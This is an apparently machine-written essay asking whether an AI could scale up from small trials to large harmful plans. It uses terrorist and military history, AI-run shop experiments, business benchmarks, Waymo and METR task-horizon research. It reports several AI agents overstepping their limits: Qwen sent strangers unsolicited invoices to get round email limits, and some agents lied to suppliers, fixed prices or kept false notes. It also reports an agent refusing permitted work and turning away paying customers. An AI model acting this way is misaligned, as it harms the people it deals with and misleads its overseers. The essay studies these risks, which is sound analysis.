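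The cult turned to biological weapons after its candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. Over the next three years, it made biological agents and released them several times in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of its Tokyo building complained of a foul smell. The cult refused to let officials inside, so they took a sample of fluid from an outside wall. Scientists didn't discover that the sample contained anthrax bacteria until 1999.

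Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. It put more effort into sarin, a nerve agent. In late 1993 it twice tried and failed to kill the leader of a rival religious movement, and the second attempt nearly killed one of the attackers. In May 1994 it attacked a lawyer who had been helping people leave the cult, but he survived. On 27 June 1994 it released sarin at night in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were hearing a land dispute against it. The judges survived, but seven other people died within days and hundreds were injured.

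Police suspected a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had been the first to call for help and whose wife was in a coma. In July, people living near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Police took soil samples there, and by November a laboratory had found traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind. A national newspaper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The cult responded by getting rid of most of its sarin and dismantling equipment for making it, which set the programme back before anyone had been arrested for it.

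Police still hesitated. The usual explanations are that they were wary of investigating a legally recognised religion and that the evidence was spread across several regional forces. Police planned a large raid for 22 March. The cult learned a raid was coming and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, hoping to disrupt the investigation. The attack killed 13 people by the usual count, and more than 5,000 sought medical treatment.

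The cult's experience in making sarin and its members' willingness to use it carried over from the earlier attacks, but for Tokyo it hurriedly made a new batch and released it by a cruder method than in Matsumoto. About ten times as many people were injured, largely because the attackers chose crowded rush-hour trains, but only about twice as many died. The Tokyo attack was the first that police could not blame on somebody else. They raided the cult two days later and arrested Asahara in May, and Japan executed him and twelve of his followers in 2018.

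Aum is therefore a strong example of a group surviving its failures, but a weaker example of skill growing with each attempt. The warning signs were extremely serious, including a nerve-agent attack that killed seven people nearly nine months before the one in Tokyo.

### The test on Flight 434

Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, planned to blow up about a dozen American airliners over the Pacific in January 1995. He and his associates started with smaller attacks. On 1 December 1994, an accomplice set off a bomb in a Manila cinema, injuring several people. Ten days later, Yousef boarded Philippine Airlines Flight 434 in Manila, left a small bomb under a seat and got off at a stopover in Cebu. The bomb exploded on the way to Tokyo, killing a Japanese passenger, Haruki Ikegami, and injuring ten others. The pilots managed to land in Okinawa.

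Yousef learned from the test that he could get a bomb past airport checks and leave the aircraft before it went off. He learned much less about coordinating several attackers across a dozen flights, and he never found out whether that would work.

Investigators knew that someone had bombed an airliner, but not that the bombing was a rehearsal. On the night of 6 January 1995, chemicals caught fire in the Manila apartment where the group was preparing. Police, already on alert for Pope John Paul II's upcoming visit to the city, searched the apartment and found bomb-making materials and a laptop with details of the flights. They arrested one of the plotters, Abdul Hakim Murad, when he returned to the building. American authorities then tightened security on flights across the Pacific. Yousef escaped, but agents captured him in Pakistan a month later.

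An accident during preparation exposed the plot after a fatal test had failed to do so, so the trial run was not the only chance for detection. Some of what the group had learned also survived the arrests, because Yousef's uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had helped to plan the airliner attacks, stayed free. He went on to organise the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Topgun and Red Flag

Militaries can practise dangerous acts legally and out of their opponents' sight. The best-known example began with the US Navy's poor results over North Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, its fighters shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for every one they lost in air combat, a figure called the exchange ratio. Only about one in ten attempts to fire a missile resulted in a kill. A review led by Captain Frank Ault found problems with both the missiles and the crews' training. The Navy had closed its gunnery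 school in 1960, when many officers expected missiles to make close dogfights rare.

In March 1969, the Navy opened the school that became known as Topgun, at Miramar in California. Its instructors flew small, agile aircraft in the style of North Vietnamese pilots in Soviet-designed MiGs. Navy pilots had also flown against real MiGs that the United States had secretly obtained. A crew that lost a mock fight landed safely and reviewed each manoeuvre with an instructor to find the mistake. This credit assignment by an expert is much faster than waiting for wins and losses to accumulate. Graduates returned to their squadrons and taught everyone else.

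When heavy air combat resumed in 1972, the Navy's exchange ratio rose to about 12.5 to 1. The Air Force, which had not introduced similar training, stayed at around 2 to 1 and did worse for part of the year.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two services also differed in other ways. The Navy mostly fought near the coast, where a ship with good radar could warn its pilots, while the Air Force flew deeper inland and met more of the newer MiG-21s. The Navy also had a better short-range missile by 1972, and it flew in more flexible formations. The Air Force avoided forcing pilots to serve a second tour, so it filled many cockpits with former bomber and transport pilots. Its results improved late in 1972, after it set up a new centre to warn pilots about approaching MiGs, which suggests that such warnings made a large difference even without a new school.

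The numbers were small as well. Twenty-five victories and 2 losses give a ratio of 12.5 to 1, and two more losses would have cut it to about 6 to 1. Topgun probably helped, because its lessons matched the faults the Navy had found, but the jump from 2.4 to 12.5 can't be credited to training alone.

The Air Force started its own large exercise, Red Flag, in Nevada in 1975. Its analysts had found that pilots were most at risk during their first ten combat missions, and Red Flag was meant to let them fly those ten missions in training. The pattern may partly reflect selection instead of learning, since skilled pilots would have been more likely to survive the first ten missions. The exercises were realistic enough that some aircrew died in accidents. The Air Force lost no aircraft in air-to-air combat in the 1991 Gulf War, but it also had better aircraft than Iraq and far better radar coverage,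 so the war was a poor test of the training.

Skill at individual fights carried over most clearly. Better dogfighting did not win the Vietnam War, which depended on much that pilots could not practise at Miramar.

### How an AI's position differs

All of these groups started with some ability to predict results. Aum had university-trained chemists, Yousef had studied engineering, and Topgun's instructors knew how a MiG turned. The history therefore supports the view that small trials help agents that already have a predictive model, but it offers little evidence on whether trials can replace one. A language model starts with much written knowledge about chemistry, business and war, but less of the know-how that people gain through hands-on practice. It may also fail to apply this knowledge, as the models in Bansal's wholesaler experiment often did.

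An AI could have an advantage in retaining what it learns. The Navy had to relearn dogfighting within a decade of closing its gunnery school, and a start-up can lose what it learned when an employee leaves. An AI that keeps notes is less exposed to such losses, unless a supervisor deletes the notes.

How much an AI can legally practise depends on whose purposes the practice serves. An AI that robs banks on its own initiative is in Yousef's position. If a developer trains the same AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, negotiate or run a simulated company, its position is closer to that of a pilot at Topgun, and nobody outside the developer needs to see its failures. An AI could acquire much of the skill needed for a harmful plan this way without making an unauthorised attempt, though it would get no practice at evading the people who run the training.

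An AI could also practice much faster than people can, though real-world feedback could still be slow. Airbnb took a year and a half to run its 250 search experiments, and Topgun's first graduates waited about three years for a serious test. An AI could try thousands of times overnight to break into a copy of a bank's computers. But after a real break-in, it might have to wait weeks to learn whether the bank's auditors had noticed.

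## What happened when AI systems moved from small trials to larger ones?

Two kinds of AI system have publicly moved from small real-world trials to larger ones. Since 2025, AI agents have run a vending machine, then a shop with employees, then small companies they invented themselves. Most of these businesses have lost money so far. Driverless cars started much earlier and now give more than half a million rides a week. So far they have injured far fewer people than human drivers do.

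### A vending machine in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began in late 2024 with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, early models struggled to link several actions together. One, Claude Sonnet 3.5, decided that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score.

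By then, Andon Labs had moved on to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to read at once.

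Claudius, an AI system running a shop in Anthropic's office, lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking them. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. These were ideal small-scale trials, since the mistakes lost little money and customers explained them in plain English, but Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes".

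Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed almost everything about Claudius's setup. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up, lists two newer models, revised instructions, software for tracking customers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London.

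Adding an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline on Claudius may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

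Some of Claudius's improvement may also reflect easier customers, since Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. In late 2025, Claudius took over a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with $1,000 and permission to spend up to $80 per order. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that within days, reporters persuaded it to cut every price to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. It finished more than $1,000 in the red.

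### A shop with a lease and staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a budget of $100,000, a hundred times the newsroom machine's. The shop's three-year lease cost $7,500 a month, so rent alone would use up the budget in a little over 13 months.

Luna, an AI that ran a store in San Francisco, found painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and wrote an employee handbook that impressed the founders, but its memory was weaker. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also kept buying candles, and it muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. The shop had lost $13,000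 by late April. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives about $13,000 as the amount spent, which may include stock that Luna could still sell.

In August, Luna, an AI store manager, fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

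Luna avoided one earlier failure. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the vending machine agents used to keep buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, whereas Luna had a better idea of how much money it had. But the shop was still losing money in September, as was a café that Andon Labs had opened in Stockholm. The vending machines, by contrast, had become profitable by the end of 2025. High rent and wages explain part of the difference. A vending machine is also easier to manage, and Petersson says that the agents do better with simpler operations.

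*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a demonstration for a business conference in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent named Vendo to buy supplies for attendees. Dozens of requests arriving at once overwhelmed Vendo. It lost track of several orders and recorded in its notes purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. False notes are a serious problem for an agent that depends on notes to remember its mistakes.

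### Simulated companies

Researchers can raise the stakes much further in a simulation. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a fictional software company to run for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and bankruptcy ended the run. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large clients. They had to use sales records, complaints and simulated social media to work out how satisfied customers were and what they would pay.

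The researchers ran each model three times. They also tested a script that kept prices fixed, focused on a few groups of customers and adjusted the company's computing capacity based on recent use.

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Final cash, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based script | not given | $15.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
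| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |

The other ten models also finished below their starting cash. Chen and colleagues found the winning script by trying a range of settings in the simulator and keeping the best. A real company can't restart and try again, so the script's win is weak evidence that habit beats foresight. The best runs make the models look more dependable than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, although all three used the same random seed, which kept much of the simulated market's behaviour the same.

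The strongest models learned from their own company's records. The simulator cleared a model's history every week, leaving only a file of notes the model had written. Each group of customers responded best to one of five advertising channels, and the model had to discover which. Guessing would put 20% of spending into the right channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that share, while three weaker models fell below it. By day 231, Opus 4.8 was using past cancellations to predict which customers would leave next.

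*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents learn from being cheated. Twelve models each ran a simulated firm for a year, starting with $200,000. About a third of the available jobs came from dishonest clients, who offered good pay and then secretly increased the work until the deadline was almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline cost the firm 35% of the advertised payment. The model could identify these clients only by the pattern of failed jobs, and it could see only its last 20 turns, so it had to write down who had cheated it.

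Two-thirds of the runs contained no list of clients to avoid. Half of the models accepted jobs from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random, and these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Only three models ended with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, and seven ended with less than they started with. How a model used its notes predicted its success better than anything else He and colleagues measured. Early failures were survivable and often repeated, but most models didn't record the lesson.

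### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three of the newest models real money to start businesses. Each model ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a website and the ability to take payments and buy advertising. All 15 businesses lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the revenue and the rules, which required the agents to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily, send no unsolicited messages and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

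| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, asked for human help 21 times and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable found real demand, mainly for reports that builders need for energy permits and for funeral programmes printed the same day. The funeral business took in $338 from two sales but had the largest loss of all 15 businesses because Fable spent so much on advertising.

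Fable may have been fairly close to breaking even. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, while Fable's five businesses spent about $1,710, judging by their revenue and losses. This comparison leaves out the cost of filling the extra orders and the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

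The agents had little chance to learn by trial and error in 77 hours. Fable's five websites made 11 sales at a rate of 1.7% per click, which implies about 650 clicks in total. An A/B test would need about 925 visitors for each version of a page to detect even a doubling of that rate. An agent could notice that nobody was buying but couldn't reliably tell which change to a page would help.

The results also come from only five businesses per model, and the holidays distorted the market. A longer run would have given customers time to return or recommend a business, and a different week might have changed the ranking.

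These losses are hard to compare with the millions made in simulation. Claude Fable 5 multiplied its money more than twelvefold in its best CEO-Bench run, while a newer version lost a fifth of its money in the real test. But the first result is the best of three 500-day runs, and the second is the average of five businesses run for three days. The simulated company also came with a product and a market, whereas the real agents had to invent a business. When Chen and colleagues cut their simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting cash there too. Much of the gap could therefore come from the short run, since a new business usually pays for advertising before it earns much. MMM-Bench can't show how much of the rest is a simulation gap, the difference between how well an agent does in a simulation and in reality.

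### Invoices to strangers

A similar test without a rule against unsolicited messages went much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers and sent 2,797 emails in total.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked code for faults, and it emailed free reports to owners of public code. When it reached its email limit, it paid for a second email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then turned to Stripe, a payments company that emails invoices to customers, and sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had never ordered. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 collected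 about 780 email addresses from people looking for jobs and advertised a CV-writing service to them so often that one recipient complained publicly. It also sent invoices when it reached its email limit, though for only $81. When Bottleneck Labs learned what was happening, it stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

Qwen's run was a small example of incremental escalation. The agent correctly predicted that Stripe's emails would get past the limits on its own emails. But it improved only at reaching people, and it wrongly predicted how strangers would react to a bill, which mattered most. Its failed attempts also drew the attention that ended the run.

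Misconduct wasn't necessary for success in other tests. Petersson told Sources that Claude models in Andon Labs' simulated vending contests lied to suppliers, invented quotes from competitors and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models. GPT-5.5 committed almost no misconduct and won a contest by charging less. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and came last, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter one. Nobody trained these agents on their profits during the tests, so the results don't show whether rewards would have strengthened the misconduct, as they do in the bank story.

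### Who did the learning?

Nearly all of the improvement between the stages of Project Vend came from changes people made. Anthropic credits newer models, better tools, clearer instructions and required checks. The closest an agent came to improving by itself was when one that designed merchandise found a way to sell some metal cubes at a profit, and even this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. Anthropic didn't train any of the models specifically to run a shop.

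Anthropic made many of the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The CEO-Bench results suggest that the software around a model can matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside their developers' commercial coding tools, the models took fewer actions per simulated day and did worse.

Experience within a run helped agents in the simulations, where the best ones found good advertising channels and some kept lists of clients to avoid. But an agent's notes helped only that agent, and only if it wrote down the right thing and read it later. Even a rule the agent had written itself could fail to help, as Luna's trouble with its attendance policy shows. Andon Labs reports that its shop and café improve noticeably with each better model, but it attributes this to the model and gives no measure of what the previous model had learned.

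People also decided when to raise the stakes. Petersson said the vending machine was going so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring", and Andon Labs moved on to a shop. Luna makes most daily decisions alone, but it wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, that it asks a human "Board" for help with broken tools and strategic uncertainty.

These businesses therefore provide little evidence that an AI could move from small trials to larger ones on its own. They provide much stronger evidence that people can learn from an AI's failures and then build or choose a better AI. That process could still produce a dangerous system, but it requires the cooperation of people who read the AI's records and can stop the run.

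### Waymo's long climb

Waymo's driverless cars went from small trials to public service over 11 years. The company began in 2009 as a Google project to drive ten 100-mile routes without a person having to take over. For years, a driver sat behind the wheel during tests and could correct a mistake before it caused a crash. In 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone in one of the project's cars through Austin, Texas. In 2017, Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb, and it opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020.

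Waymo next expanded to San Francisco, which has steep hills and crowded streets. California allowed the company to charge for driverless rides across the city in August 2023, and anyone could use the service from June 2024. Waymo began taking ordinary passengers on freeways in November 2025. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and about ten times as many by November 2026.

Regulators controlled many of these steps. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and federal regulators have required reports of crashes since 2021. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that starting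 small and expanding in stages can work for a dangerous task.

The evidence on deaths is weaker, because deaths are rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. At their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is

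−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo car. A single death raises the distance needed, even if the company wasn't at fault.

Waymo's record shows only how expansion went for a company that survived it. Its main American rival, Cruise, was expanding in San Francisco at the same time. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused it of withholding part of the video. A few seconds of bad driving and the company's response to them ended a robotaxi program with years of practice. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the program in December 2024.

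As with the vending machines, people do much of the learning. Waymo's engineers study failures, retrain the software and send the new version to every car. This spreads a lesson quickly, but also means every car can make the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where it would go.

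### Problems that appeared at scale

Some problems were hard to see while Waymo's fleet was small. In 2024, the company taught its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, which worked well on the street. But when dozens of the cars began sharing a parking lot in San Francisco, they honked at one another at four in the morning as they parked.

The power cut of 20 December 2025 was more serious. A fire at a substation left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and stalled cars blocked streets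 that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request was still sensible on its own, and the failure appeared only when a large power cut affected a large fleet. Thousands of ordinary trips would not have revealed this threshold effect. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help.

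Other failures continued after the first attempt to fix them. By early December 2025, the Austin school district had counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus. Several happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The district had cameras on its buses and kept reporting the violations, and Waymo issued a recall that month to change the software again.

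On 11 November 2026, about a year after freeway rides opened to the public, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and had no fix yet for one of them.

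## Do skills and habits learned on small tasks carry over to large ones?

Both an AI's competence (its ability to do the work) and its conduct (how it tends to behave while doing it) could carry over from small tasks to a large one, and either can transfer without the other. An AI that had learned to pad expense claims might go on to falsify a whole company's accounts, but lack the skill to get the fraud past an auditor. Another AI might be able to run a fraud for years but have no tendency to commit one. Researchers have studied the two separately, mostly measuring competence on long programming tasks and conduct by rewarding models for cheating and observing how their other behavior changes.

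### How errors build up

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI can do fairly well in small trials and still almost never finish a task ten times as long, even when no step is harder.

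The same arithmetic makes progress easy to miss. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to give the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the AI could now do tasks ten times as long.

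All this assumes that mistakes are final. Suppose the AI makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. But the AI can only repair mistakes that it notices and that are reversible. Programmers can usually find mistakes by running tests and undo them by restoring an earlier version. Someone who emails a ransom demand to the wrong person may notice at once but can't take it back.

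Breaking a task into stages helps even more. An AI that is 99% reliable on each step would need about 23,000 attempts on average to complete 1,000 steps without a failure. If it could save its progress every 100 steps and repeat only the stage that failed, it would need about 27 attempts, each covering one stage. This is the best case for incremental escalation, but about 17 of those attempts would fail, and the calculation assumes that no failure damages earlier stages or makes the next attempt harder.

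### How long a task can an AI finish?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that AI agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step. METR summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI is usually several times faster.

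| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The later figures are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now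 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow.

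The trend compares different models, though, so it shows that developers keep building AI that can do longer tasks, not that any one AI worked its way up from short tasks to long ones. Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily after that. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and an AI that found the first tenfold increase easy could badly underestimate the second.

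METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By that standard, robbing a hundred small banks one after another is a short task, however much money it brings in. A coordinated attack on a national banking system would be a long one if each part depended on the others.

Retrying also helps less than an average success rate would suggest. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task the AI always fails is useless unless it does something differently.

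### Work that a computer cannot score

METR's original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. The November update added some tasks that required judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

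This probably reflects how developers train the models, since training by reward is harder when success is slow or difficult to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

The gap looks large inside AI companies too. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with estimates based on METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the trend-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference may come from Naam's method, which infers a METR horizon from a model's scores on other tests. But even if the true gap were only a third as large,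 an AI that could handle tasks as long as a workday in METR's tests could handle only tasks of less than an hour in a company's ordinary research.

A plan to take power would rely heavily on judgment, and it would also face opponents. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents. A faulty program stays the same while an AI debugs it, but a bank's security staff respond to a break-in by changing passwords, calling the police and looking for the intruder. Completing a week-long programming task is therefore weak evidence that an AI could sustain a week-long campaign against people who respond.

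### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's 2025 results roughly fitted a very simple rule. For each minute of work, measured in human time, an AI had a constant chance of failing, so each model had a half-life like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h).

If an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, one with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this rule, an AI that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Ord took the rule's good fit to AI agents' results as a sign that they were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks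 than the rule predicted.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had let the failure rate change over the course of a task, using the formula

0.5^((t/h)^k),

where k = 1 gives the constant rate and a lower k means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an AI with a 40-hour horizon, this changes the chance of completing a 400-hour task from 0.1% to about 6%. It also makes the AI less dependable on short tasks, with 99% reliability only up to about 2 minutes. METR's own curve fits the data about as well and puts the limit for 99% reliability roughly 20 times higher. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how large a task an AI could do if it could afford to fail only once in a hundred attempts.

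The failure rate may also be falling without any task becoming safer. Suppose an AI attempts 100 long tasks. Half are easy, with a 1% chance of failure every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. About 26% of the attempts fail in the first hour. By the sixth hour, nearly all the hard tasks have already failed, so only 2.6% of the remaining attempts fail in that hour.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during a task, because all three could produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. In METR's data, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. This suggests that much of the variation in outcomes comes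 from differences between tasks. Zhao also discusses an anonymous paper that used repeated attempts to correct for differences in difficulty and found that the risk of failure rose as a task went on.

Even these corrections assume that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two openly available models. Each model worked on the same problem at two lengths, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the shared steps in all four experiments. The longer lists in the instructions accounted for about half of the drop in one model and the largest part of it in the other. The problems were artificial, but the result suggests that an AI may get worse at steps it has already practised when they become part of a longer task.

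### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out plans badly, so they designed a task that needed no planning. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

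Nearly all of the seven models in this experiment got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The models also became less accurate on individual turns as they went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the decline.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation, sometimes correcting all of the model's earlier answers and sometimes inserting wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Using a larger model removed most of the difficulty with long records but not the effect of earlier errors. They suggest that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, so when the record is full of mistakes, it tends to make another.

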